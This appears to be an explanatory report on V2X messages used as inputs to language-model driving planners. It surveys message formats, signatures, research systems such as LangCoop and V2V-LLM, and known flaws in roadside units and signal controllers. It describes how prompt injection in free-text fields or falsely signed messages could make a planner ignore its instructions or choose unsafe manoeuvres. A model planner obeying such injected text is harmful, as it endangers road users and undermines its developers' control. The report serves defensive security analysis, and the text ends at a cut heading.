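# False and manipulated V2X messages as inputs to language models that drive

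## How messages from outside reach a language model that drives

Vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, is the exchange of digital messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, road infrastructure, pedestrians' devices or networks. It provides information that a car's own cameras and radar cannot, such as a vehicle braking behind a lorry, ice past the next bend, or the seconds left before a light turns red. Engineers designed the messages for conventional software, which applies fixed rules to each field separately. Researchers now also pass this information to large language models and use them to help decide how a vehicle should drive. These models are programs trained on vast amounts of text that produce an answer to any text they receive.

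A false message can mislead both conventional software and a language model. The language model has a second weakness because it receives facts and instructions in the same text. A sender who controls some of that text may be able to change the model's task as well as its information about the road.

The use of language models to process V2X messages on real roads is still limited. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes research and pilot projects in which language models summarise V2X messages, assist operators and support decisions at the roadside. It adds that these models are not yet part of safety-critical control loops. For now, vehicles in which a language model uses received messages to choose a manoeuvre exist mainly in simulators and design papers.

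### Senders and routes

The term V2X covers a vehicle's communication with several kinds of partner, rather than one radio technology. The introductory tutorial *Day 10｜從車內走向車外* (日班工頭, 2026) sorts these partners into other vehicles, infrastructure, pedestrians and networks. Nearby vehicles can send their position and speed directly by radio. A roadside unit, a radio and computer beside the road, exchanges messages with passing traffic. Over the mobile network, a vehicle can also reach distant computers, including fleet servers, through which an operator or manufacturer sends guidance, maps, software updates or the outputs of models.

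A single piece of information often takes several of these routes in turn. A traffic management centre may send news of roadworks over its own network to a roadside unit, which then broadcasts it to nearby cars. The unit repackages the centre's record without observing the roadworks itself, so an error in that record can reach every vehicle that passes any of the centre's units.

### Numbers, codes and text

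The type of message determines whether a sender can address a language model in words. In Europe, the standards body ETSI defines the types, and ETSI's *ITS Container*, the common message header, numbers them: hazard warnings are type 1, position broadcasts type 2, signal timing type 4 and intersection maps type 5. The American counterpart is a message dictionary, SAE International's *J2735* (2024).

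The most frequent messages are position broadcasts, in which a vehicle sends its position, speed and heading up to ten times a second. The American version is the Basic Safety Message (BSM), and the European one is the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), which ETSI's *Specification of Cooperative Awareness Basic Service* (2022) defines. Dewangan and Msahli note that the core of both messages is structured numeric fields. Messages that carry signal timing and intersection maps are similar. ETSI defines them mostly as typed values such as times, counters and speeds.

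Hazard warnings carry more information. ETSI's *Decentralized Environmental Notification Service* (2024) specifies the European format, the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM). A DENM has a header followed by up to four containers. The management container holds an identifier for the event, its position, the time it was detected and its expected duration. A situation container gives the type of event, a location container describes the approach to it, and an optional fourth container can hold extra information such as roadworks details. The event type is a cause code from a fixed list, such as 2 for an accident, 3 for roadworks or 94 for a stationary vehicle. ETSI foresees that a receiving vehicle may show the warning to its driver or, for precisely located events, feed it to driving automation.

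Almost everything in a DENM is therefore a number or a choice from a list, but a few fields accept text, including the description of dangerous goods. In *DangerousGoodsExtended*, a definition of that field for the widely used robotics framework ROS, the company name and emergency action code can each be up to 24 characters long, enough for three or four words.

American roadside equipment broadcasts the traveller information message, which can contain advisories, work zones, generic signs, speed limits and exit services. *Infrastructure Connectivity Certification Test Procedures for Infrastructure-Based Connected Automated Vehicle Components* (Yoseph, Balse and colleagues, 2020), written for the US Department of Transportation, sets out tests of this message based on the 2016 edition of J2735. Under each heading, the sender can use either a numeric code between 0 and 65535 or text of 1 to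 500 characters, which allows about eighty English words. The tests check that the text is present, has a permitted length and matches the operator's input. They don't check what the text means, which is reasonable for a test of encoding, but a certified roadside unit can therefore broadcast any sentence that fits.

V2X systems also carry text alongside the standard messages. Dewangan and Msahli list maintenance notifications, navigation updates, operators' dashboards and companion phone apps among the channels that bring natural language into these systems. In some experimental systems, vehicles normally cooperate by exchanging free text.

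### What a signature proves

V2X receivers use digital signatures to decide which messages to accept. Each signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys, a private key that the sender keeps secret and a public key that it makes available. Before sending a message, the sender's software computes a digest, a short value that changes if even one bit of the message changes, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message, but no one can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check without the private key.

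The receiver must still find out whether the public key belongs to a legitimate device. It relies on a certificate authority, an organisation whose own public key every receiver holds in advance. The authority issues a certificate, a small signed file that ties a device's public key to a set of permissions. When a message arrives, the vehicle checks the authority's signature on the certificate, the certificate's dates, whether the authority has revoked it, and finally the signature on the message. Certificates for ordinary vehicles usually carry no name or number plate, to protect privacy, so the receiver usually learns only that the message came from some device to which the authority granted these permissions.

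For hazard warnings, ETSI assigns one permission bit in the certificate to each cause code, so a device may be allowed to report a breakdown but not roadworks. A receiver accepts a signed warning if its content matches those bits. But according to a note in the standard, a device with permission to sign a type of event cannot necessarily detect every event of that type.

A valid signature establishes that an authorised device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message is true. 日班工頭 separates four checks and the gap each one leaves. Authenticity does not show that the device observed correctly, and integrity does not rule out bad data at the source. A fresh timestamp guards against someone replaying an old signed message but does not show that the reported event is real. Plausibility checks come closest to testing the content, but they can misjudge unusual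 situations. An uncompromised roadside unit with a broken sensor sends errors with valid signatures, and an attacker who controls a unit's keys can sign false messages.

Dewangan and Msahli put the attacker's aim into a short formula. Let *f* be the system that turns inputs into decisions, *x′* an input that the attacker has shaped, and *Y*<sub>unsafe</sub> the set of outputs that break the system's safety policy. The attacker looks for an input such that

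*f*(*x′*) ∈ *Y*<sub>unsafe</sub> while VERIFY(*x′*) = true.

The second condition is passing the signature check. The attacker meets it from the start, so stronger cryptography does not help against them. The security literature calls this an authorised or insider attacker.

### The planner and its prompt

Conventionally, an automated vehicle's perception stage finds objects and lanes, its planning stage chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and its control stage turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. A language-model planner takes over part of the planning stage by proposing manoeuvres, speeds or trajectories. Some versions accept camera images as well as text.

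*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) proposes an architecture with two agents. The "Driving Strategy Agent" receives V2X messages, infrastructure broadcasts and fleet guidance, along with summaries from the vehicle's sensors. It compares possible manoeuvres and recommends a lane change, a following distance or a route. The "Personal Agent" talks to the passenger, queries services such as map servers, and passes on the passenger's goals. Neither agent operates the brakes or steering. Every recommendation first goes through a deterministic safety check, a fixed set of rules outside the language model that covers collision distances, acceleration limits, road geometry and traffic law. The way the architecture divides these tasks is a useful reference, though it is a design for analysing threats and no one has built the vehicle.

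The planner receives a prompt, which is all the text, and sometimes images, that a model is given before it answers. In a driving system, the developer's standing instructions usually come first and set out the task, the permitted manoeuvres and the required form of the answer. A description of the scene follows, giving the vehicle's speed, its lane and the objects around it, and then received messages appear as further lines. In systems that use retrieval, outside information can also enter the prompt from a database. Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, describe how such a system searches the database, which may contain live incident reports, and attaches what it finds to the prompt.

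The codes in a message have to be turned into words for the language model. A DENM, for example, represents roadworks with the number 3. For American traveller information, SAE International's *ITIS Phrase Lists (International Traveler Information Systems)* (2020) offers wording for the codes, but the wording is not binding, and different tables of phrases can all conform to the standard. Two cars can therefore receive the same signed code and put different sentences in their prompts. The choice of words can affect the result. Karim and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhen and colleagues converted tables of crash data into short narratives and had three models, all now old, classify each crash by severity. Careful prompting, which included rewording sensitive labels such as "Fatal accident", substantially improved the classifications.

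Once V2X messages are in the prompt, the model processes them and the rest of the prompt as one sequence. Developers mark which parts come from them and which come from elsewhere, and they train models to give the developers' instructions priority. This priority is a learned tendency, which is weaker than the separation between program and data that conventional software can enforce. For example, conventional software can read a speed from a numeric field in a way that allows the value to be used only as a speed.

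### False information and prompt injection

A message from outside can cause harm in two ways. It can contain false information, such as an invented obstacle or a wrong speed, which misleads the model without instructing it. The model may reason correctly from it and still choose a bad manoeuvre. A message can also carry a prompt injection, which is text that makes the model treat an outsider's data as an instruction. The model's information about the road may then be accurate, but the injected text has changed how it decides what to do.

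Several defences can detect false information. A consistency check compares a message's claim with data from the vehicle's own sensors, and a consensus check compares it with reports from other senders. Misbehaviour detection, an established branch of V2X security, looks for implausible content in correctly signed messages, such as a car that jumps fifty metres between two broadcasts. All these methods need a claim to test. An injected instruction may contain none, or it may accompany an entirely true warning, in which case the sensor data and the reports from neighbouring vehicles will support the message that carries it.

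A developer can defend against injection by dropping free-text fields, replacing them with phrases from a fixed list, filtering suspicious wording or restricting the answers that the model may give. The first two measures are drastic but effective for the fields concerned. A numeric field cannot hold a sentence, but it can still hold a false number. Neither measure helps against false information, because a false speed limit of 30 looks exactly like a true one.

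Authority, rather than grammar, separates a legitimate direction from an injection. Honest roadworks notices are full of commands, such as merge left, slow down and follow the diversion. The coded fields contain commands too, since ETSI's definition of the roadworks data includes a speed limit and a recommended path. A filter that removed every imperative would remove much of what makes the messages useful. A road operator may set a speed limit, and the planner should take account of it. But neither the road operator nor anyone else who can get text into the message has the authority to change the planner's standing instructions, such as the requirement to consult its own sensors before changing lane.

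### A roadworks warning, step by step

In an invented but ordinary case, a car travels at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway with two lanes in each direction. A crew has closed that lane 600 metres ahead, about 22 seconds away, and a lorry blocks the car's view of the cones. A roadside unit broadcasts a warning, and the car's language-model planner has to decide what to do.

1. The road operator's staff record the closure at the traffic management centre. They may enter the wrong lane or forget to delete the entry when the crew goes home. An intruder in the centre's systems could invent a closure. Every later step would then transmit the mistake faithfully.

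2. The roadside unit builds a DENM with cause code 3, the position of the works, the closed lane and a temporary limit of 70 km/h, and signs it. Some of this may be missing. The *Dutch C-ITS Corridor Profile* (2016), for example, makes the event type compulsory and the closed lanes optional, so a valid warning can leave open which lane to avoid. Anyone who controls the unit can sign false roadworks as easily as real ones.

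3. The car receives the message and verifies it. If someone has altered the warning in transit, or if the certificate lacks the roadworks bit, the car rejects it. A false warning from an authorised unit passes. So can a false all-clear: ETSI allows a station other than the original sender to report that an event has ended, and a receiver that trusts this report may discard the earlier warning. A dishonest sender could in this way make real roadworks disappear.

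4. The car's software works out whether the warning concerns it, by comparing its own route with the approach paths in the message. An error in satellite positioning may place the car on a parallel road. A sender can also draw the approach paths so that they take in vehicles with no reason to react.

5. The software looks for confirmation from the car's sensors and finds none, because the lorry is in the way. Missing confirmation is no evidence against the warning. This difficulty runs through the whole subject: messages are worth most where the car cannot see, and there the car is least able to check them. Reports from other vehicles could help, unless one attacker poses as several of them.

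6. A converter turns the fields into a line of text, such as "Roadworks in 600 m, right lane closed, speed limit 70 km/h". It may name the wrong lane, since ETSI permits a second description of the same lanes with the numbering of a separate intersection map. In this example the line comes wholly from codes, and the sender has no influence on its wording. Had the notice arrived as a traveller information message with a text field, and had the converter copied that text unchanged, the sender's own sentences would now be in the prompt. This is the point at which injection becomes possible.

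7. The planner receives the line together with its standing instructions and the description of the scene, and it proposes to slow to 70 km/h and move left. It can go wrong even if the line is true, by ignoring the warning or by overlooking a car in the left lane. With a false line it makes the same proposal for no reason. With an injected instruction it might set aside the scene description altogether.

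8. The deterministic safety check examines the proposal. If a car is alongside in the left lane, it blocks the lane change, whatever the reason for the proposal. If the gap is large enough and the braking gentle enough, the proposal passes. Rules about distances and acceleration cannot reveal that the right lane was open all along, so a needless but physically safe manoeuvre goes ahead, as it would in every other car that received and believed the same message.

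## Driving systems built to share information in words

In the roadworks example, the car's own software turned the codes in a standard message into the line of text that reached the planner. Several research groups have built systems in which the sender or a roadside model writes that text instead. They hope words will let vehicles share what codes and sensor data leave out, especially what another vehicle is about to do.

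### The case for language

Cooperating vehicles can send each other raw data from cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), finished results such as a list of detected objects, or features, the arrays of numbers that a neural network computes while turning raw data into results. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, a position paper by Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), criticizes all three. Raw data take too much bandwidth. Features are useful only to a receiver with a compatible network, and even two networks of the same design can mislead each other, without any error message, if their training differed slightly. Lists of objects are small, but they do not tell the receiver what the sender intends.

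Gao and colleagues argue that a sentence has three advantages. First, it is compact. In under 100 bytes, a car can report that it is slowing because a cyclist on the right shoulder looks unsteady, which conveys the hazard, a judgement about it, the planned action and the reason. Second, it can express intent. For example, a car at a junction without signals can announce that it is giving way because another car arrived first. Third, any vehicle with a suitable model can read it, regardless of the vehicle's manufacturer or sensors.

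Compactness is the weakest of these reasons for using words. In the position paper's comparison, lists of object positions also fit comfortably within the limits of all three radio technologies it considers, and a DENM expresses roadworks with a single number. Words save bandwidth only when the alternative is images, lidar data or neural network features. Intent and compatibility are better reasons, although a car can also announce its intended path as a list of coordinates.

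### LangCoop: cars that describe what they see

Gao, Wu and colleagues, in *LangCoop*, had already tried the idea in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their system works in four steps.

1. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, examines the view from the car's front camera and answers a series of prompts. It describes the weather, traffic and road, then the road users that matter. The software gives it the position of the next point on the route, and it states how it would get there, for example by moving slightly left while keeping its distance from the vehicle in front.

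2. The software combines these answers with the car's location, velocity and acceleration in a message called a LangPack, which takes up less than 2 kilobytes. The location and motion data are numbers. The descriptions of the scene, the objects, the goal and the intent are free text.

3. A receiving car converts the positions to its own frame of reference and corrects for the difference in time. It then adds the sender's descriptions and intent to its own and passes everything to its model.

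4. The model answers with driving signals. In most of the experiments these are a series of speeds and turning curvatures. The system can also produce waypoints, or direct commands for steering, throttle and brake.

Gao and colleagues do not describe any filter on the incoming text or any check of its claims against the receiver's camera. Any LangCoop car within the simulated radio range of 200 metres can therefore write into another car's prompt, and the model's response to that prompt sets that car's speed and direction.

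They tested the system on ten scenarios in one simulated town, with two cooperating cars among ordinary traffic. The planner was GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The driving score is the percentage of the route a car completes, multiplied by one minus a penalty for collisions and violations, so a faultless run scores 100.

| What the cars exchanged | Driving score, car 1 | Driving score, car 2 | Average data sent |
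|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | 11.35 | 0 |
| Camera images | 15.3 | 31.3 | 43.1 KB |
| LangPack | 35.1 | 42.8 | 1.8 KB |
| Images and LangPack | 33.1 | 48.8 | 44.9 KB |

The text used about 96% less data than the images and helped both cars more. The gain over driving alone is large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences in the table may be noise. In two other experiments, GPT-4o-mini driving without messages completed 56% and 70% of its route, compared with about 30% here. All the scores are far below a safe driver's.

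The evidence that cars driven by different language models can work together is mixed. When one car used GPT-4o-mini and the other Gemini 2.0, sharing images and text raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 18.2 to 59.1 and Gemini's from 12.6 to 45.3. When Llama 3.2 drove the second car, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 16.7 to 51.9, but Llama's rose only from 11.5 to 12.6, and it completed less of its route than it did without sharing. Gao and colleagues conclude that both vehicles benefited, which overstates the result for Llama. A weak model may make poor use of the messages it receives, even when all the cars share a language.

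The prompt's wording greatly affected the driving. When prompted for driving signals directly, without the intermediate descriptions, the two cars scored only 2.7 and 0.7. Adding an explicit instruction to avoid collisions substantially improved the driving. These changes were to the developers' instructions rather than to received messages, but both go into the same prompt.

In one illustrated run, a leading car approaches an intersection and includes in its message that it will slow down a little. The car behind had planned to continue, but it slows too after receiving the message. Gao and colleagues present this as successful cooperation, which it is when the messages are honest. A single run cannot establish that the message caused the change, but LangCoop is designed to allow such influence, and later attacks on its vehicles exploit it.

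### One central model for several cars

In LangCoop, every car has its own planner, whereas *V2V-LLM* (Chiu, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model on a central computer to serve all the cars nearby. Each car runs an object detector on its lidar data and sends the features and detections to the central computer. A car can then send a question in ordinary language, such as whether anything is hidden behind the vehicle in front or which path it should take. The model combines the data from all the cars and answers in words and coordinates. For a planning question, the answer is six path points covering the next three seconds.

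Chiu and colleagues tested the model on two sets of recordings of real drives, in which two cars with lidar travelled close to each other. On one set, giving the model data from both cars instead of one reduced the share of suggested paths that led to a collision from 4.57% to 3.00%. The average distance from the path the car really took fell from 6.55 to 4.99 metres. On the other set, the collision rate fell from 9.21% to 6.89%. These tests were open-loop, meaning that the recorded car kept to its original path whatever the model proposed, so the model never had to handle a situation created by its own earlier mistake.

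Messages to the central model lack most of the compactness for which advocates favor language. Each car sends about 0.2 megabytes at every time step, more than a hundred times the size of a LangPack. Almost all of this is features, and the only text is the car's question, which is at most 200 bytes.

A dishonest car's question affects only the answer that car receives, but its features and detections go into the answers for every car. Invented detections are therefore a more promising way to mislead other cars, and they require no words. Chiu and colleagues tested bad data only in the form of random errors and delays. Position errors with a standard deviation of one metre raised the collision rate from 3.00% to 3.86%, and a delay of one second raised it to 4.09%. An attacker would choose the most harmful error, so these figures don't indicate how well the model would withstand an attack.

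A smaller prototype, described in *Exploring LLM in Semantic Communication for V2X Networks* (2026), uses a central model to command five cars in a simple traffic simulation. The cars send short sentences to a server, reporting for instance that there is no obstacle or car within 120 metres. The server combines these reports with a database of earlier positions and actions, and GPT-4o tells each car how far to advance or whether to change lane. Using sentences cut traffic to the server by about a third, from 12,498 to 8,305 bits per second. The comparison somewhat favours sentences, because the alternative was a wordy data format with lists of thirteen distances, many of them empty. A compact numeric code would probably have used less data than either. The study did not measure delays or collision rates.

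In its demonstration, car 3 reports an obstacle, and the server orders it to advance 5 units in the next step instead of 10. The server also orders car 4 to advance 15, to open a gap between them. Car 3's report therefore changes the speed of a car it never contacted. A false report would presumably have had the same effect, and the server's database would have recorded the resulting moves for use in later decisions.

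### Text from the roadside

Roadside cameras can see past a lorry that blocks a driver's view. In *V2X-UniPool*, Luo, Yang and colleagues propose a system in which equipment at an intersection turns such observations into text for passing cars. GPT-4o examines the camera images and fills in structured fields, including a prediction of what will happen next and a free-text explanation. Other software adds lidar data, maps and signal timings.

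The system stores the results in a database. The static part holds signs, lane markings and road geometry. The dynamic part holds vehicle positions and traffic light states, which the system updates at least ten times a second, and slower-changing information such as congestion, roadworks and collision alerts, which it updates about once a second. The roadside equipment broadcasts a snapshot of the database. Each car selects the entries that match its time and place, then prompts its model with them and its own camera images to predict future speeds and curvatures.

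One broadcast takes about 151 kilobytes. Of the competing systems in the comparison, the most accurate needed 12.4 megabytes, and the one that sent the least data needed 809 kilobytes. If the broadcast were all prose, 151 kilobytes would still hold about 25,000 English words, compared with about eighty in a field of the American traveller information message.

On recordings of real traffic, the extra information improved planning modestly. With GPT-4o in the car, the planning error after 4.5 seconds fell from 2.74 to 2.56 metres, while with GPT-4.1 Mini it hardly changed, from 3.11 to 3.10. Collision rates were already close to zero for most models. These tests were also open-loop. Luo and colleagues say they are preparing a version in which the model's decisions affect the simulated traffic.

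In this design, the operator of the roadside equipment can write directly into the prompt, as can anyone who takes control of that equipment, but other cars cannot. A vision-language model writes some of the fields, so a person might also influence them by placing something misleading in front of the camera. The output sets a car's planned speed and path, and every passing car receives the same broadcast.

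In *ARGUS* (Salehi, Iturria-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), cars send text to a roadside unit. A model in each car writes a caption of about 200 bytes describing what the camera sees. The car sends the caption with a novelty score, which measures how much the scene differs from what the car has recently seen. A language model in the unit, Llama 3.2, reads the reports from all the cars in one prompt. It labels each car normal, monitor, request detail or elevate, gives a short reason, and notes which cars seem to be reporting the same event. The system logs these labels for human operators and does not send them to the cars.

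Any reporting car can therefore write into this prompt. Because all the captions share the prompt, a manipulative caption might alter the labels of other cars as well as the sender's. The labels cannot make a car brake, so the damage would be limited to the log unless an operator acted on it.

Software without a language model handles the more consequential tasks. One module searches each caption for words related to nine concepts, such as pedestrian or obstacle, and applies eight fixed rules to decide whether there is a hazard. Another divides the radio bandwidth, largely according to the novelty scores. This separation protects the tasks from injected instructions but not from false information. A caption that mentions an invented obstacle still triggers a hazard rule, and a car that exaggerates its novelty score can get more bandwidth.

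In simulations with real road images, ARGUS detected 88% of hazards and used 86% less bandwidth than the best competing method, which detected 69%. The fixed rules made the hazard decisions, so the result shows little about how reliable the language model's labels are.

### Ambiguity, delay and trust

In their position paper advocating language, Gao and colleagues accept that a word like "nearby" is less precise than coordinates, but argue that messages can include distances where these matter and that warnings often don't need precision. For example, a car told of a pedestrian in front of the black SUV to its right has enough information to slow down. This argument is reasonable for warnings, where the safe response is nearly always the same, but less convincing for merging into a gap, where a few metres decide whether the manoeuvre is safe. Gao and colleagues accept that numbers should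 accompany language in such cases, with language remaining the main protocol.

They also concede that large models are slow, but attribute this to the models rather than to the use of language. They argue that a car already using such a model to drive may as well communicate in the model's language. Chen, Wu and Lee (2026) disagree in *LACO*. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and many driving models produce a path without writing anything, so for them every sentence is extra work. Reducing a detailed internal picture of the scene to a few sentences also loses information.

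Chen and colleagues have cars exchange part of their models' internal state instead of sentences. This state consists of the numbers a model keeps about the images and text it has already processed. Other cars can still influence the receiving car this way. When cars shared the full state, a receiving car with a clear lane could brake for a hazard that existed only from the other car's viewpoint. The researchers reduced this confusion by sharing only the state from the model's early layers, which come before the layers where an action starts to take shape. Although they dealt with honest cars, their observation suggests that a message without words can override what a car sees for itself. A person also cannot read such a message to check it.

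Another way to save time is to communicate only when the model is uncertain. In *SwarmDrive* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each car runs a small language model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of manoeuvres. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the car requests its neighbours' probabilities and computes a weighted average. At one simulated intersection with a blocked view, assuming a fast future radio network, this raised the share of runs without a collision or other failure from 68.9% to 94.1% and the average decision time from 145 to 151 milliseconds. With assumptions closer to present radio technology, the share was 83.5% and the average decision took 219 milliseconds.

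A list of probabilities cannot carry an instruction, but the prompts that Qiu and colleagues published also ask neighbours for a short message with a recommended manoeuvre. A dishonest car could also gain influence over the averaging by claiming to be closer to the point of conflict than it is, because the closest car gets the most weight and each car reports its own position. Qiu and colleagues leave methods for handling untrustworthy or faulty senders to future work.

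The position paper discusses security only in outline. Gao and colleagues grant that a universal language may make vehicles easier to manipulate, and they suggest that cars copy human habits by obeying a person in police uniform with valid identification but not a small child. V2X certificates already serve much of the uniform's purpose, but they do not show that what the sender says is true.

### No evidence of use in production cars

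These systems have run only in simulators and on recorded data. Karim and colleagues describe a more modest application, V2X-LLM, which explains live data from connected-vehicle corridors, predicts traffic states and gives navigation advice, but does not control vehicles.

In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications through May 2026 and found that researchers across the wider field also evaluate cooperative driving mainly in simulation, on prepared benchmarks and offline. They add that coordination based on large models has no verifiable real-time safety guarantees in open traffic.

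This research provides no evidence that any production vehicle in 2026 feeds V2X messages to a language-model planner. It also cannot rule it out, because manufacturers do not have to publish how their vehicles work.

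## False messages with valid signatures from roadside equipment

The cooperative systems described so far rely on honest senders. An attacker can get a false message past the signature check by taking over a device that holds valid keys, feeding false data to a device that signs whatever it receives, or obtaining a certificate from an authority that vehicles trust.

A car's own V2X unit keeps its private key in a tamper-resistant chip, so an attacker cannot easily copy the key. But the unit gets the car's speed and position over an internal network, and it signs whatever it receives. *SECREDAS* (van der Ploeg, van de Sluis and colleagues, 2023) explains that someone who has broken into that network can overwrite the values before they reach the unit. Some attacks do not even need a break-in. The paper suggests that a bag of ice close to a sensor might make a car broadcast warnings of a slippery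 road in midsummer.

An attacker can do more with roadside equipment than with a single car, because the equipment's certificates allow it to announce speed limits, roadworks, lane layouts and the state of traffic lights.

### Flaws in a commercial roadside unit

In August 2025, the security researcher Jon Gaines published seven vulnerabilities in two models of Kapsch TrafficCom roadside units. He examined six units, some new and some used (Gaines, 2025, *Roadside to Everyone*). He lists Colorado, Ohio, the port of Bilbao and Ipswich in Australia among the places that have installed the company's equipment, though some of these places may have a newer model that he did not test.

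Most of the flaws are failures of access control. NVD's *CVE-2025-25734* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a command console that requires no login and lets an attacker run any code while the unit starts up. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25735* (2025), the unit also does not stop software running on it from altering its firmware, the basic software that loads before the operating system. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25733* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that an attacker close to the unit can alter the memory that holds this firmware. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25732* (2025) explains that an attacker can become the unit's administrator by replacing stored password data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25737* (2025) describes weak password requirements for the firmware settings. The other two flaws are unprotected administrator access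 to one model's mobile-network modem and an unlocked processor mode that operates beneath the operating system.

The official severity ratings are moderate. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25734* (2025) rates the start-up flaw 6.8 out of 10, and the institute rates the others as low as 5.3. Such scores are lower when an attack requires physical access, which is more reasonable for a server in a locked room than for a box beside a public road. Gaines found that brief access was enough for lasting control. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the start-up flaw in October 2025 and, according to the vulnerability catalogue GCVE (2025), found no exploitation, no way to automate an attack, and a "total" technical impact.

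Gaines contacted Kapsch several times and never heard back. The two NVD entries link to product pages but not to any advisory or fix from the company.

In this first phase, he aimed to control the operating system. He left the V2X software for a second phase and did not set out to forge a signed warning. But an attacker with administrator access controls the programs that compose the unit's broadcasts. If the unit keeps its keys in a protected chip, the attacker may be unable to copy them for use elsewhere, but could probably make the unit itself sign false messages, just as a car's unit signs false speeds.

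### False data from a signal controller

At a junction, the roadside unit gets the state of the lights from the signal controller, the computer that decides when they change. An attacker who can influence the controller does not need the unit's keys.

Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, examined Open Controller, SCOPE and openTLC, three controllers whose source code is public. Open Controller comes from a project with the city of Helsinki, which has tried it on real signals. SCOPE received US government funding, and its developer tested it at a junction in Orlando. Gao and Liu found 17 flaws across the three controllers and classified them by the access an attacker would need.

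Anyone who could reach the controller's network could exploit four of the flaws without logging in. In the configuration of Open Controller that Gao and Liu tested, an attacker with this access could stop the controller or dictate the signals. Stopping and restarting it during a green phase turned the light straight from green to red, with no yellow, in all ten runs. SCOPE accepted unsafe timing values, which made it skip the yellow phase or cut the pedestrians' time from 10 seconds to 5. Another four flaws required permission to send data as a vehicle detector, and one required access to local engineering settings.

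Seven of the flaws took effect without an attacker. In openTLC, for example, the list of conflicting movements omitted three pairs that cross, and the controller gave both movements in each pair a green light at the same time. Gao and Liu found no way for an attacker to exploit the last of the 17 flaws.

They wrote and tested corrections, one of which only partly worked. They describe a plan to inform the developers and, for Open Controller, the operators of the Helsinki trial, but report no response. The tests ran the controllers' software in isolation. Real signal cabinets usually contain a separate monitor that can override dangerous combinations of lights, so some of these faults might never appear at a real intersection. The tests also covered only three open-source programs, so they don't show how common such faults are in commercial controllers.

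Gao and Liu did not connect the controllers to a V2X radio, so the effect on V2X messages is an inference. That effect depends on where the error enters. If the controller turns two crossing directions green, the roadside unit will sign an accurate report of a dangerous junction, and a car's camera will show the same lights. If the attacker alters the data between the controller and the roadside unit, the message will differ from the lights, and a car whose camera can see them may detect the mismatch.

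### Certificate authorities and the European trust list

A more ambitious attacker might try to join the system that issues certificates. ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport systems, says that trust in this system starts from a root certificate authority. Authorities below the root give each device a long-term credential that proves its identity. The device uses this credential to request short-lived certificates and signs its messages with them. The European Union publishes a list of the root authorities that receivers should trust.

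*All Cars Are Broadcasting* (Misell, 2026), a talk published by the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, covers how this works in practice. European V2X messages travel as simple Wi-Fi packets, which anyone with a cheap microcontroller can send and receive, so keeping strangers out depends on the certificates. According to its abstract, the talk explains how audience members can get their own root authority onto the EU's list.

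If ordinary vehicles would trust such an authority, the consequences could be worse than those of a hijacked roadside unit. A hijacker gets the permissions of one device, while a dishonest root authority could approve any number of invented devices, with permissions of its choosing, until someone removed it from the list. The abstract does not identify a flaw. A newcomer might get in through a mistake in the procedure or by meeting conditions open to every applicant. The abstract also mentions no official response and no case of anyone sending false messages this way.

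### Advice and orders

The harm that a false message can do depends partly on whether the receiver is free to doubt it. Jiang and Gu (2026), in *Mode 0*, propose a roadside station that could both advise vehicles and order them to stop. It would belong to the traffic authority and would combine a radio with elevated sensors and a computer. Most of the proposal concerns the sharing of radio channels, which is also the only part that Jiang and Gu simulated. They support the power to give orders by argument alone, but they set out usefully what a receiver should establish before it obeys:

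- **Authenticity:** which station issued the order. The signature and certificate establish this.
- **Integrity:** that nobody has changed the order. The signature establishes this too.
- **Freshness:** that the order is not a recording of an old one, whose signature would still be valid. Jiang and Gu would make receivers check when and where the station created the message and when it expires. They would also number the orders, so that a vehicle could reject any that was not newer than the last one it accepted from that station.
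- **Authority:** that this station may give this kind of order in this place. The certificate would need a special permission, valid only in the station's own zone, which ordinary vehicles would not have.

A genuine and recent order from a station in the next town would therefore still fail the check for authority.

By default, the station would only advise vehicles. This suits hazards that could cause a single collision, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, because a vehicle can weigh the warning against other evidence. Jiang and Gu reserve the compulsory stop, or "escalation", for hazards that keep causing crashes until traffic stops, such as sudden dense fog at a tunnel exit. They argue that a driver with two seconds' warning may need all of that time to perceive the hazard, decide and act.

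A vehicle would have to treat an escalation like a red light. The station could issue one by itself only if its own sensors contributed to the evidence, too many vehicles were approaching to rely on voluntary compliance, and the traffic authority had approved such orders in advance for that type of hazard. An official could also order an escalation for a place that the station's sensors do not cover. An escalation would lapse unless the station kept renewing it, so a lost cancellation message would prolong the stop by at most one validity period.

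A stolen credential is much more dangerous if a roadside station can compel vehicles to act. A vehicle can disregard a false advisory, but a false escalation would force several vehicles to brake at motorway speed and could cause the crashes that escalations are meant to prevent. The conditions on evidence and traffic density would not prevent this if the attacker controlled the station, because the station's own software applies them.

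Vehicles could still detect that an order contradicts their sensor data and report it, and the authorities could then revoke the credential. Jiang and Gu concede that this detection is weakest where escalation is most needed, because the hazard may lie beyond what any vehicle can sense. They propose short-lived certificates to limit the damage. Other possible measures are confirmation from several sources or a second independent authorisation for each order. Jiang and Gu leave open whether revocation could ever be fast enough.

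The proposal does not consider that a language-model planner would receive the message as text in a prompt, which does not show the certificate that proves authority. An ordinary notice that claimed compliance was compulsory could therefore look just like a real order. Conventional software would have to check the permission in the certificate first, and it would be safer for that software to carry out binding orders itself than to pass them to the model as text.

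### Rules that check the content

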